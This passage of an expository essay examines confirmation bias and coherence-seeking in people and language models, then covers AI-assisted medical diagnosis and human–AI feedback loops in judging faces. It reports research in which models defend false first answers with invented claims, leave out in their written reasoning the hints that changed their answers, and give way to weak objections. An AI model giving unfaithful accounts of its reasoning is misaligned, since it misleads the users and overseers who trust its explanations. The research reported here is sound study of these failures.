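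By the end of 2025, the best models showed almost none of this bias on simple syllogisms. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, gave 160 syllogisms to 14 models. Six judged more than 95% correctly, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 99.6%. The bias score was a model's accuracy when logic and belief agreed minus its accuracy when they conflicted. It averaged 10.8 percentage points, but was below 2 points for the four most accurate models.

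The large belief-bias scores of some weaker models are partly an artefact of how the study labelled its problems. Half of the syllogisms used invented words such as "blargs", and the study counted all the conclusions of these syllogisms as unbelievable. As a result, 64 of the 82 problems on which logic and belief supposedly agreed were invalid arguments with "unbelievable" conclusions. A model that rejected every argument without reading it would get those 64 right and seem to have a belief bias of 52 points.

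The published figures allow a rough correction. The last column below shows the score each model would have received if it had accepted valid and invalid arguments at its actual rates, regardless of their content.

| Model | Accuracy | Reported bias (points) | Expected with no belief bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.2% | +46.9 | +43 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.8% | +31.6 | +23 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 72.7% | +28.0 | +30 |
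| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 88.9% | +12.5 | +2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.4% | −13.7 | −25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | +0.9 | 0 |

Only the difference between the last two columns can reflect belief. That difference is about 4 points for Llama 3.2 3B, which has the largest reported bias. Gemma 3 27B accepted too many arguments of every kind, which made it seem to have the opposite of the human bias. After the correction, it leans toward believable conclusions by about 11 points. Across all 14 models, the average bias falls from 10.8 points to about 4.

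The cause of the bias is less clear. According to *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), researchers who traced the computations inside models found mechanisms for logical reasoning that don't depend on content, but these were entangled with the models' knowledge of the world. The system in that paper avoids the problem by having a language model translate each sentence into a logical formula and a conventional theorem-proving program decide whether the conclusion follows. The prover has no information about whether cigarettes are addictive, so believability can affect the result only through a mistake in translation.

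For syllogisms, the claim that people and models share a bias was reasonable in 2024 but no longer describes the best models well. A person who checks an argument with one of these models should usually get the right answer, if they are willing to accept a conclusion they don't believe.

### False claims in defence of a false answer

A model's first answer can act like a prior belief, because text that begins with a definite answer usually goes on to support it.

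Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, tested this with questions that the models of the time couldn't answer in one step. In one set, the question was whether a number was prime, and the correct answer was always yes. GPT-4 answered that 9677 was not prime and gave the false factorization 13 × 745. When asked in a new conversation whether 13 divides 9677, it answered no. Other sets covered United States senators and connecting flights. GPT-4 and ChatGPT both began with yes or no more than 95% of the time, so they committed to an answer before doing any working. GPT-4 got 17% of the questions right, but it rejected 87% of its own false supporting claims when asked about them in a new conversation. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own.

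Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models made these claims to stay consistent with their first answer, not because they lacked the knowledge. The evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because the right answer to every separate check was no, and a model that often answered no would have scored well with little knowledge. The low accuracy on prime numbers is also less strange than it seems. Only about 11% of numbers in the range the researchers used are prime, so "not prime" was a sensible guess, and the mistake was to invent a factorisation to support it.

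Asking the models to think step by step removed all the errors about senators and most of the others. But about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained false claims of the same kind, because a mistake in an early step could lead to more. Today's reasoning models write out their steps by default, so they rarely need to commit to an answer in the first word. They can still build on an early mistake if they don't correct it.

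More recently, Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, had openly available models of different sizes write long factual answers and checked each claim against the web. A claim was more likely to be unsupported if it followed an unsupported claim than if it followed a supported one. The risk was 1.08 times as high in the smallest Qwen3 model and 1.71 times as high in one with 8 billion parameters.

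Chakrabarti's figures show that bigger models are more accurate overall, although he says they are less reliable. After a supported claim, the smallest model's next claim was unsupported 74% of the time and the larger one's 29%. Multiplying these rates by the relative risks gives about 80% and 50% after an unsupported claim, so the larger model did better in both situations. Larger models get worse faster as they write, but they start with a much lower rate of unsupported claims. On one benchmark, the share of unsupported claims rose over an answer from 11% to about 28% in the largest model, and from 63% to about 72% in the smallest.

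It is hard to show that one error causes the next, because a model may simply have reached a subject it knows little about. Chakrabarti partly addresses this by comparing claims only within answers that contained both kinds. He also made the models less likely, as they wrote, to choose words on which they and a stronger model disagreed unusually strongly. This reduced later unsupported claims by 35% to 74%. But the stronger model's knowledge guided the intervention, so the improvement could come from that knowledge as well as from breaking a chain of errors.

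The first false statement may also come from the user, as in Rosenbacke and colleagues' question about the imaginary Atlas Sheep.

### Too sure of an answer, and too easily talked out of it

People often complain that AI assistants are stubborn, and also that they give in as soon as anyone objects. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, found both tendencies in the same models. They asked the small open model Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. The model then received advice, supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy, and gave a final answer. In half the trials it could see its first answer, and in the other half the researchers replaced that answer with "xx", which isn't possible with people because they remember what they said.

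The model gave a different final answer in 32.5% of trials when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. Some of the changes in the hidden condition were random variation between runs. But seeing the first answer also raised the model's confidence by about 21 points, although the answer contained no new information. Psychologists call it choice-supportive bias when people view an option more favourably because they chose it.

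The model wasn't simply copying whatever answer was on the page. To test this, the researchers used a very easy task, saying which of two numbers was even, and replaced the model's answer with the wrong one. The model changed the wrong answer in 74.5% of trials, compared with 8.8% when its real answer was shown. In another test, the effect disappeared when they told the model that the visible answer had come from a different model. The final answer then differed from the first in 33.2% of trials when the first answer was visible and in 31.3% when it was hidden.

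The same model gave too much weight to disagreement. Suppose it is 80% sure of its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time chooses the other one. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should become

(0.80 × 0.30) / (0.80 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.70) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 63%

The model should be less sure but keep its answer. With the first answer hidden, opposing advice changed the model's confidence by an average of 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule would allow. In this example, a change that large would lower its confidence to about 37%, and it would switch. Even an adviser described as 50% accurate, no better than a coin toss, usually changed the model's answer if the model had been less than 77% confident. Supporting advice had almost exactly the effect it should have.

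Kumaran and colleagues distinguish this from confirmation bias because the model didn't give extra weight to advice that agreed with it. Ordinary sycophancy doesn't explain it either, since a sycophantic model would also overweight agreement and wouldn't keep its visible answer. GPT-4o and OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview also kept visible answers more often. These models are now old, and latitude questions leave little room for argument, so the exact figures may not apply to current assistants.

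In a conversation, a model's previous answers normally remain in its input. If the user accepts an answer without comment, later answers are therefore likely to agree with it, whether it is right or wrong. The model may also change its answer in response to an objection that doesn't justify the change.

### Reasons that come after the answer

A model's explanation can be coherent and still have little to do with how the model reached its answer. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues showed this in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) by asking models the same comparison in both directions, such as whether one river is longer than another and, separately, whether the second is longer than the first. Some models repeatedly answered yes to both questions, or no to both, and wrote a plausible argument each time. At least one argument in each pair must be wrong, and a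 preference for saying yes or no explains the pattern better than the arguments do.

This was fairly common in small models, at 13% for GPT-4o mini and 7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the rate was only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. So the test gives little support to the idea that reasoning models generally decide first and invent their reasons afterwards.

However, reasoning models do leave out influences on their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. In the remaining cases, the written reasoning gave other grounds for the answer.

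A user's opinion is a hint of this kind. If an assistant leans toward that opinion and then supports it with arguments that don't mention the user, those arguments will look like independent support. The students in Evans and colleagues' experiments may also have relied on their beliefs without mentioning them when they explained why a conclusion they disbelieved didn't follow.

### GPT-4o's essays about Putin

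People who write an essay against their own opinion tend to shift their opinion toward what they wrote, especially if they felt free to refuse. The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, an unpleasant tension between what people have done and what they believe, which they relieve by changing the belief. In *Kernels of selfhood* (2025), Steven Lehr, Mahzarin Banaji and colleagues tested GPT-4o for a similar effect by having it write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then evaluate him. Its evaluations shifted toward the essay's position, and shifted much further when the prompt had let it choose which essay to write. Lehr and colleagues described this as a functional analogue of humanlike selfhood but left open how it comes about.

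*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) describes two approaches that critics of such claims usually take. They either show that the humanlike behaviour breaks down when the task changes slightly, or explain it without assuming anything like a mind. Both approaches apply here. Lehr and colleagues tested one model's attitude to one politician, so the effect may not be general. There is also a simpler explanation. The essay was still part of the conversation, and a favourable evaluation is a likely continuation of text that has just praised someone. Offering a choice could make that continuation even more likely, because people who choose to praise a politician usually like him.

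Drawing on Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, researchers could test this by giving GPT-4o the same essay and saying that another model wrote it. If the evaluations moved just as far, the presence of the text would be enough to explain the result. If they moved less, authorship would matter, but that wouldn't prove that the model has a self. In human writing, people agree with their own earlier statements more often than with other people's, and a model could learn that pattern.

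Grzankowski and colleagues think that neither approach rules out every kind of mental state in language models. They would attribute beliefs and desires to models in a modest sense, but want much stronger grounds before attributing consciousness. When people judge a model's advice, how the model behaves matters more than this dispute. After a model has argued for one side, its assessment of the question is unreliable, whatever the cause.

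### What agreement is worth as evidence

Coherence must sometimes be good evidence, since courts and scientists rely on it all the time. The philosopher C. I. Lewis gave the standard example in 1946. Several witnesses, none of them very reliable, tell the same story without having spoken to one another. It would be a remarkable coincidence if they had all made the same mistake, so the story is probably true.

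We can calculate the strength of the argument. Suppose there are ten suspects, all equally likely to be guilty. Each witness names the culprit 70% of the time and otherwise is equally likely to name any of the other nine, so a witness has a 1 in 30 chance of naming any particular innocent suspect. Now imagine 1,000 such crimes, with the gardener as one of the suspects in each.

- The gardener is guilty in 100 of the crimes. One witness names him in 70 of these, and two independent witnesses both name him in 49.
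- He is innocent in 900. One witness names him by mistake in 30 of these, and two independent witnesses both do so in only one.

The gardener is guilty in 70% of cases where one witness names him and 98% of cases where two independent witnesses do.

If the second witness only repeats the first, both name the suspect in the same 100 cases as before, and the chance of guilt stays at 70%. More generally, if the second witness copies the first in a share *c* of cases, the chance that a suspect named by both is guilty is *A*/(*A* + *B*), where *A* = 0.7 × [*c* + 0.7(1 − *c*)] and *B* = 0.3 × [*c* + (1 − *c*)/30].

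| How often the second witness copies | Chance that a suspect named by both is guilty |
|---|---|
| Never | 98% |
| 10% of the time | 93% |
| 50% of the time | 79% |
| Always | 70% |

Even 10% copying raises the chance that the two witnesses are agreeing on an innocent person from 2% to 7%.

The witnesses must also do better than guessing. If each were right only 10% of the time, the rate for guessing among ten suspects, their agreement would leave the gardener's chance of guilt at 10%. The example further assumes that mistakes are spread across the suspects. If all mistaken witnesses named the gardener because he looked suspicious, two independent witnesses who named him would be right only 38% of the time.

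Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), and Erik Olsson, in *Against Coherence* (2005), later proved that no measure of coherence can guarantee that the more coherent of two stories is the more probable one. This is true even when the witnesses are independent and at least somewhat reliable, and other relevant factors are equal. Which story is more probable can depend on how reliable the witnesses are, and that can't be learned from the stories alone. Bovens and Hartmann still thought that coherence could rank some pairs of stories.

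### A witness who has read the first statement

A user who asks "I think it was the gardener, do you agree?" has given the assistant an answer before hearing its own. If the assistant agrees, the user needs to know how often it would have named the gardener without hearing the user's opinion. If it sometimes adopts the user's view, its agreement is weaker evidence than that of an independent source with the same accuracy. In the table above, agreement from an assistant that copied half the time should raise a user's confidence from 70% to 79%. A user who mistook the assistant for an independent source would be 98% sure.

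Disagreement keeps its value even if the assistant often copies the user. Suppose the user names the gardener and the assistant names the cook. The assistant can't have copied this answer, so it doesn't matter how often it copies in other cases. With the same accuracy on both sides, the gardener and the cook are now equally likely to be guilty, at 42% each. An assistant that tends to agree with its users is therefore most informative when it disagrees.

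This calculation assumes that an assistant either copies the user's opinion or doesn't, but real influence is more gradual. It also leaves out the opposite tendency, since a model might disagree with the user to stay consistent with its own earlier answer. Still, it gives a more exact meaning to what Rosenbacke and colleagues call false confirmation, which is the user's mistake of counting one opinion twice.

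A reader can make the same mistake with a single answer by treating an assistant's five reasons for a conclusion as five independent pieces of evidence. If the model produced those reasons to support an answer it had already given, they are closer to one piece of evidence. The six points in the Quest case had the same weakness once the students had begun to lean toward a verdict.

### When coherence is a reasonable guide

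Coherence-seeking is not irrational in general, and Simon and Read regard it as overwhelmingly useful. They illustrate this with a smudged three-letter word whose first and last letters could each be B or D, and whose middle letter could be E or F. Only one of the eight combinations, "bed", is an English word, so readers see it at once and stop noticing that the letters are unclear. They are right to adjust the evidence to fit the conclusion here, because their knowledge of English is reliable.

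Belief bias has a similar defence. If a valid argument leads to a false conclusion, at least one premise must be false. Someone who believes that all cigarettes are addictive is right to distrust an argument that some are not, and the premise that no addictive things are cheap is doubtful. In the experiment, rejecting the argument counted as an error because the task was only to judge whether the conclusion followed from the premises. Outside a logic test, people usually want to know whether to believe the conclusion, and what they already know is relevant to that.

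Coherence is a good guide if most of the background beliefs are true, or if the sources that agree are independent. A person who asks an assistant about a mistaken belief doesn't meet the first condition, at least on that subject. If they state the belief in the question, the assistant's answer may not be independent of it either. They can recover much of that independence by asking in a new conversation without revealing what they think, as police do when they question witnesses separately. The assistant then can't copy the belief from the question, but it may still have learned the same misconception from its training text.

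## Medical diagnosis with an assistant

Doctors can also settle on a first diagnosis because it fits what they have seen, and stop looking for others. This mistake is called premature closure. Suppose a 70-year-old man comes to an emergency department with sudden pain in his side, and the doctor diagnoses a kidney stone. A swollen, leaking aorta can cause the same pain, and an ultrasound scan would show the swelling, but the doctor doesn't order one because a kidney stone already explains the pain.

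Stopping the search for a diagnosis early is usually sensible, since most patients with ordinary symptoms have ordinary illnesses and nobody can test everyone for everything. It becomes a bias when doctors stop even though a cheap test could still rule out something dangerous.

It is hard to say how often cognitive errors lead to wrong diagnoses. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) reviews research in which most diagnostic errors came from faulty judgement rather than missing knowledge, with premature closure the most common fault. It also cites a study of emergency medicine in which cognitive errors contributed to up to 92% of the diagnostic errors doctors reported. But that figure covers every kind of cognitive error, and doctors can report only the errors they know about. In an experiment with psychiatrists, 13% searched mainly for evidence that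 supported their first diagnosis, which made them more likely to end up with a wrong one.

### How well models diagnose

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a program that makes language models act as a panel of doctors. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the program had 83% accuracy on very hard cases, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

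In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, an earlier version of the study, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), the physician or program starts with a short summary and must ask questions or order tests to learn more. A separate language model holds the full record and reveals only what they ask for. Participants decide when to stop, so they can stop gathering information too early, which is impossible when a written case supplies every finding at once. One member of MAI-DxO's simulated panel is assigned to challenge the leading diagnosis and propose tests that could refute it, but the overall scores don't show how much that role contributes.

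The comparison probably overstates the program's advantage. In *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, a report for the Korean news site iNews24, 박 (2026) writes that the hard set consisted of 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and that physicians without reference materials solved 22% of them. 박 also cites an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that the physicians were internists and general practitioners, whereas a hospital would give such cases to specialists or a team.

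Simulated cases also leave out the patient. A real patient may forget a symptom, play down how much they drink, or look much sicker than their notes suggest. Journals choose unusual cases with a confirmed diagnosis, so a score on them can't show how often the program would pursue a rare disease in someone with a cold. Microsoft and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston have begun a study of real patients.

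Another 2026 study in *Science* used the records of 76 real emergency patients. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o1 model made a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians, a difference of about nine patients. Newer models may do better, since o1 dates from 2024. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) notes that o1 worked from text alone, while doctors at a bedside also have to interpret images, sounds and a patient's manner.

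### Whether an early diagnosis pulls the model

A model that is accurate on average can still commit to a diagnosis too early. M3 Global Research describes a 2026 study in *JAMA Network Open* by Rao and colleagues, in which models settled prematurely on one diagnosis when the evidence was uncertain and several diseases were possible. Michigan Public reports that earlier models were also poor at listing alternative diagnoses, but that newer ones have improved.

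A doctor's own suspicion could add to the problem. MAI-DxO wasn't given a doctor's opinion, but a doctor who asks an assistant "Is this a kidney stone?" has suggested a diagnosis. In the experiments described earlier, Gemma 3 gave too much weight to an adviser who disagreed with it, and reasoning models often didn't mention hints that had changed their answers. An assistant might adopt the doctor's diagnosis without saying that the doctor's question influenced it. Both experiments used older models and neither involved patients, so we can't infer from them how large the effect would be in a hospital today.

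### Pathologists and a tumour estimate

Rosbach and colleagues studied what happens when a program and an expert make similar mistakes. Before some genetic tests on a tumour, a pathologist estimates what percentage of the cells in the sample are tumour cells. If the true percentage is too low, the test may miss a mutation. Twenty-eight specialists, more than half with over 15 years' experience, estimated this percentage for 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with a prediction from an image-recognition program. The program was very accurate on about half the images and made realistic mistakes on the others. For half the images, the specialists had a ten-second countdown.

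The main analysis included only cases where the final estimate was off by more than five percentage points and where the program's estimate and both of the specialist's estimates erred in the same direction. For each additional point between the program's estimate and the specialist's first estimate, the final estimate was 0.61 points further from the program's. The paper treats this as a sign that specialists follow advice more closely when it resembles their own view.

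But an expert with no such preference would produce the same number by always moving 39% of the way toward the program's prediction. For example, if the expert first estimated 30% and the program predicted 50%, the final estimate would be 37.8%. That is 12.2 points from the prediction, or 0.61 times the original distance of 20 points. Rosbach and colleagues recognised this problem and ran a second analysis to estimate how much each source influenced the final answer.

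| | Weight on own first estimate | Weight on program | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program within 15 points of first estimate (78 cases) | 0.25 | 0.60 | 3.87 |
| Program further away (139 cases) | 0.47 | 0.43 | 3.24 |

When the program was close to their own view, the specialists were more confident and seem to have relied on it more. But the first row includes only cases in which the program and the final estimate were wrong in the same direction, while the second doesn't require the program to have been wrong.

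The specialists also reassessed each image in the second session, and nobody recorded what they would have estimated then without the program. When the program's prediction was close to a specialist's first estimate, it was also likely to be close to that unaided second estimate. Some of the weight of 0.60 may therefore reflect the specialists' own judgement. A group that repeated the task without the program would have shown how much of it did.

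Both analyses excluded every final estimate that was nearly right, so they can't show whether the program made the specialists more or less accurate overall.

Rosbach and colleagues expected time pressure to strengthen confirmation bias, but their measure of it, 0.61 overall, fell from 0.65 without the countdown to 0.56 with it. They concluded that hurried specialists had less confirmation bias but deferred to the program more. These may be the same finding. By the arithmetic above, the measure would be 0.65 if specialists moved 35% of the way toward the program, and 0.56 if they moved 44%. A separate measure of reliance also rose with the countdown, from 0.49 to 0.55. So hurried people seem to rely on advice more, whether or not they agree with it.

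### Trusting advice that agrees

In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) gave mental health professionals and psychology students descriptions of patients and assessments from a mock AI system. Participants were more likely to trust and accept a recommendation if it matched their own initial diagnosis. Those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical of recommendations that didn't match. Bashkirova and Krpan interpret this as confirmation bias.

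However, some of it is how a careful person should treat an unfamiliar system. Suppose there are three possible diagnoses and a psychologist is right 70% of the time. The psychologist thinks the system is equally likely to be good, meaning right 80% of the time, or useless, meaning that it picks at random. A good system will agree with the psychologist in 59% of cases:

0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.59

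The psychologist and the system can also agree because both pick the same wrong diagnosis. A useless system will agree with the psychologist in 33% of cases. By Bayes' rule, one agreement should raise the psychologist's belief that the system is good from 50% to 64%, and one disagreement should lower it from 50% to 38%. A psychologist who is right 90% of the time should lower it to 29% after one disagreement. If experts are as accurate as they claim, it is therefore reasonable for them to trust a system more when it agrees with them, and to be more sceptical than others when it disagrees. To demonstrate a bias, an experiment would have to show that trust changes by more than Bayes' rule implies, or that people still prefer advice that agrees with them once they know how often the system is right.

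The same question arises when patients diagnose themselves. In *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), 81 people, most of them under 35, read eight descriptions of symptoms and chose one of three diagnoses for each. They then heard a spoken recommendation, supposedly from an AI system. The experimenters made it agree with the participant's choice in four cases and contradict it in the other four.

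Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of cases when the assistant disagreed with them and in 1.2% when it agreed. On a seven-point scale, their confidence rose by 0.96 points after the assistant agreed but fell by only 0.09 after it disagreed. The researchers tested a humanlike and a machine-like voice and found no measurable difference between them.

The first result is unsurprising, because someone whose choice has just been confirmed has no reason to change it. The second seems to be better evidence of confirmation bias. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues argue that an unbiased person would lose about as much confidence after a contradiction as they would gain after agreement. But they overlook that people can switch diagnoses and become confident in the new one.

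Suppose two people who follow Bayes' rule are each 60% sure of their choice and give the other two diagnoses 20% each. One thinks the assistant is right half the time and the other thinks it is right 80% of the time. Both assume that when it is wrong, it is equally likely to give either of the wrong diagnoses.

| Believed accuracy of the assistant | Confidence after agreement | Confidence after a contradiction |
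|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 50%, keeping the first choice |
| 80% | 92% | 67%, switching to the assistant's choice |

On average, their confidence rises by 24 points after agreement and falls by about 2 after a contradiction. The participants followed a similar pattern. After a contradiction, those who kept their diagnosis lost 0.36 points of confidence on a seven-point scale, while those who switched gained 0.24. The calculation shows that the uneven change in confidence could occur without any confirmation bias. It doesn't prove that the participants were unbiased, since a rating on that scale isn't a probability.

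The more worrying result may be that, after two or three sentences of explanation, people gave up nearly half of the diagnoses that the recording contradicted. The experimenters weren't medical professionals and didn't score the diagnoses for correctness, so we can't tell how often switching would have been a mistake.

### When both are wrong

In a doctoral thesis, Rosenbacke (2025) distinguishes three errors that a doctor can make with an AI system. In a "true conflict" error, the doctor is wrong and rejects correct advice. In a "false conflict" error, the doctor is right but accepts wrong advice. In false confirmation, the doctor and the AI system are both wrong.

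Only a false conflict clearly adds an error, because the doctor would have been right alone. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite preliminary evidence from Qazi and colleagues that wrong recommendations from language models can affect even users trained in both medicine and AI. It is harder to determine how much harm false confirmation does. Rosbach and colleagues describe an earlier study by Rosenbacke in which doctors assessed the risk of recurring ear infections. Almost none of them revised a wrong judgement that the system had confirmed, and these cases made up two-thirds of all errors. But the doctors had been wrong before they saw the advice, so the system's failure to correct them doesn't show that it made their judgements worse.

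False confirmation does add to the harm if it causes premature closure. The doctor with the kidney stone diagnosis might have ordered a scan out of lingering doubt, and an assistant that agreed could remove that doubt. To measure this, researchers would have to let doctors order more tests and compare how many they order with and without the assistant's advice. People in the voice experiment took an average of 2.7 seconds to make their final choice after agreement and 6.0 seconds after a contradiction. But they had no way to seek more information, so the difference is only weak evidence that agreement stops people from looking further.

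### Pooling separate diagnoses

Diagnoses that doctors and models make independently can also be combined. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) used 2,133 written cases from an online platform where doctors practise diagnosis. The doctors had submitted 40,762 ranked lists of possible diagnoses. The researchers asked five models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, for the five most likely diagnoses in each case.

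A program first matched different names for the same disease. It then gave each diagnosis a score of 1 for a first place, 1/2 for a second, 1/3 for a third and so on, multiplied by a weight for whoever had suggested it. Adding up the scores produced the joint list. In this invented example, two physicians and a model consider the man with pain in his side:

| | Physician A (weight 1) | Physician B (weight 1) | Model (weight 1.5) | Total |
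|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking aorta | 2nd: 0.5 | 2nd: 0.5 | 2nd: 0.75 | 1.75 |
| Kidney infection | | | 1st: 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Kidney stone | 1st: 1 | | | 1 |
| Muscle strain | | 1st: 1 | | 1 |

The leaking aorta comes out on top although nobody put it first, because the three first choices are all different.

The researchers learned the weights from one-fifth of the cases and tested the method on the rest. Every contributor started with a weight of 1. In the simplest version, a contributor who got a case right gained weight equal to the share of the group that got it wrong, so a correct answer earned more weight when fewer others gave it. Each model had its own weight, but all the physicians shared one because many of them had diagnosed only a few cases.

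Combining one physician with one model gave better results than either alone, an effect called complementarity. Four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician, yet adding a physician improved the results of every model. Adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician.

Physicians could help because they caught some diagnoses that the models missed. The model with the fewest omissions left the correct diagnosis off its list in 34% of cases, and individual physicians left it off in 49%. If these omissions had been independent, both would have missed the diagnosis in about 17% of cases. The paper's figures imply that both missed it in about 24%, so cases that were hard for one tended to be hard for the other. Still, a physician listed the correct diagnosis in 30% of the cases that the model missed, or about 10% of all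 cases.

Wrong answers were also less likely to coincide. When a physician and a model were both wrong, they chose the same wrong diagnosis less often than two models did. With more than 83,000 disorders to choose from, unrelated mistakes rarely add up, whereas two people or models who recognise the correct disease will name the same one. (The general mathematics of pooling comes later.)

Physicians contribute less as models improve. The model that missed the correct diagnosis most often did so in 54% of cases, and a physician supplied it in 38% of those, or about 21% of all cases. That is twice what a physician could add to the best model. Physicians would probably add less to models from late 2026, though this would depend on which cases those models still got wrong.

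Zöller and colleagues also warn that the gains are likely to be smaller in practice. The platform's editors may have preferred instructive cases and left out many of the simple ones that physicians see on a normal working day. The method also needs a record of each contributor's accuracy, though even weighting contributors equally generally worked better than a single model or physician.

### From a joint list to one doctor's decision

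The physicians and models in Zöller and colleagues' study worked separately, so neither could copy the other. The scoring rule gave a model the same weight whether or not it agreed with the physicians. The people in the advice experiments had already formed an opinion and decided for themselves how much weight to give the advice. They could reject good advice or give up a correct diagnosis, which a fixed rule prevents.

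But a doctor still has to decide how to treat the patient. If the doctor reads the joint list as advice, the same problems can return, and Zöller and colleagues leave open whether the list would improve the final decision. If the assistant gives its diagnosis before the doctor has formed one, the doctor may also stop at the assistant's first diagnosis. It is probably safest for the doctor to write down a list first, and for the assistant to produce its own without seeing the doctor's.

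Doctors could save time by asking for a second human opinion only when they disagree with the AI system. *AI and XAI second opinion* describes a dispute among medical ethicists over this approach. Kempt and Nagel would accept an AI system as the second opinion unless its conclusion differed significantly from the doctor's. Jongsma and Sand want a second human opinion even when the system agrees, because it may be confirming a wrong diagnosis.

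In the melanoma data that Wies, Hauser and Brinker reanalysed, the unaided doctors and the classifier would have agreed in about 66% of cases and disagreed in 34%. Kempt and Nagel's rule would therefore have sent about a third of the cases to another doctor. The doctors and the classifier were both wrong in about 10% of all cases, or roughly 15% of those where they agreed, and these errors would have gone unchecked. Jongsma and Sand's rule would have given another doctor a chance to catch them, but would have required reviewing about three times as many cases.

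## Judging faces: a small bias that grows between people and a trained model

In most of the advice experiments so far, researchers planted the system's mistakes. Outside the laboratory, a system often learns its mistakes from data that people produced, and its advice may then exaggerate a common human error. Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested this in experiments with 1,401 people, reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. They concluded that small errors can grow into much larger ones as they pass from people to an AI system and back.

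### From people to a network and back

In the main experiment, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and said whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. The researchers had made the faces by blending a sad and a happy expression in different proportions, so they knew the correct answer for each set. The correct answer was "more sad" for half of the sets, but people gave that answer 53.08% of the time.

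Glickman and Sharot then used these people's 5,000 answers to train a neural network, a program that learns to classify images from labelled examples. Finally, 50 new people did the task alone and then with the network. In each of 300 trials, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer, and could change their own. The table shows only the answers they gave before seeing the network's.

| | Answered "more sad" |
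|---|---|
| Original participants | 53.08% |
| Network trained on their answers | 65.33% |
| New participants, alone | 49.9% |
| New participants with the network, all trials | 56.3% |
| New participants with the network, first 50 trials | 50.72% |
| New participants with the network, last 50 trials | 61.44% |

The new participants had learned to answer "more sad" more often. They weren't just copying the network, because they hadn't yet seen its answer to the set in front of them.

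The new participants had no overall bias left to amplify, although the effect is usually described as the network amplifying people's bias. They chose "more sad" 52% of the time in their first block of trials alone and 49% in later blocks. The original participants had also improved with practice, from 57% to 52%. So the network brought back an error that people were correcting by themselves.

People also had some reason to follow the network. It classified 66% of new sets correctly, compared with 63% for the original participants. Together with the shares of "more sad" answers, these figures imply that the network was right on 81% of the sad sets and 51% of the happy ones, while people were right on 66% and 60%. Someone who always followed it would have been slightly more accurate overall, but worse at recognising happy faces.

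### Why the network exaggerated the bias

Suppose 53 out of 100 people call an ambiguous face sad. A program trained to match as many of those answers as possible should say "sad" every time, which matches 53% of them. If it said "sad" at random 53% of the time, it would match only 0.53² + 0.47², or about 50.2%. Rewarding accuracy therefore makes the program's bias toward "sad" much larger than people's.

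When some cases are clear, the exaggeration is smaller. For example, 100 sets of faces might include 35 that are obviously sad, 35 that are obviously happy and 30 that are unclear. If people label the obvious ones correctly and call 18 of the unclear ones sad, 53% of their labels are "sad". A program that learns the majority answer for unclear sets will call all 30 sad, so 65% of its labels will be "sad".

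Glickman and Sharot checked this explanation by training the same network on other labels. Bias here is the number of percentage points by which the share of "more sad" responses exceeds 50%.

| Labels used for training | Labels that were correct | Bias in the labels | Bias in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| Correct answers, with 3% switched to "more sad" | 97% | 3 | 3 |
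| People's answers | 63% | 3 | 15 |
| Random answers, with slightly more "more sad" | 50% | 3 | 50 |

The last three sets of labels were equally biased, but the network exaggerated the bias only when the labels were also noisy. With random labels, it could learn nothing useful from the faces and classified every set of faces as sad.

A language model wouldn't necessarily exaggerate the bias. Training on text prediction rewards accurate probabilities, so a language model trained on the ambiguous face should learn to give "sad" a probability of 53%. It would still exaggerate the bias if it always output its most probable answer, or if later training, such as training on raters' approval, made it favour one answer more strongly.

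There is some evidence that language models exaggerate people's impressions of faces. Lehr, Lothe and Banaji (2026), in *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, showed models pairs of computer-generated faces and asked which person was more competent. People tend to agree on which faces look competent, although looks reveal little or nothing about character. GPT-4o chose the face with the higher typical human rating 88% of the time, and three newer models did so 89% to 96% of the time. Lehr and colleagues estimated from earlier ratings that people would choose that face about 63% of the time.

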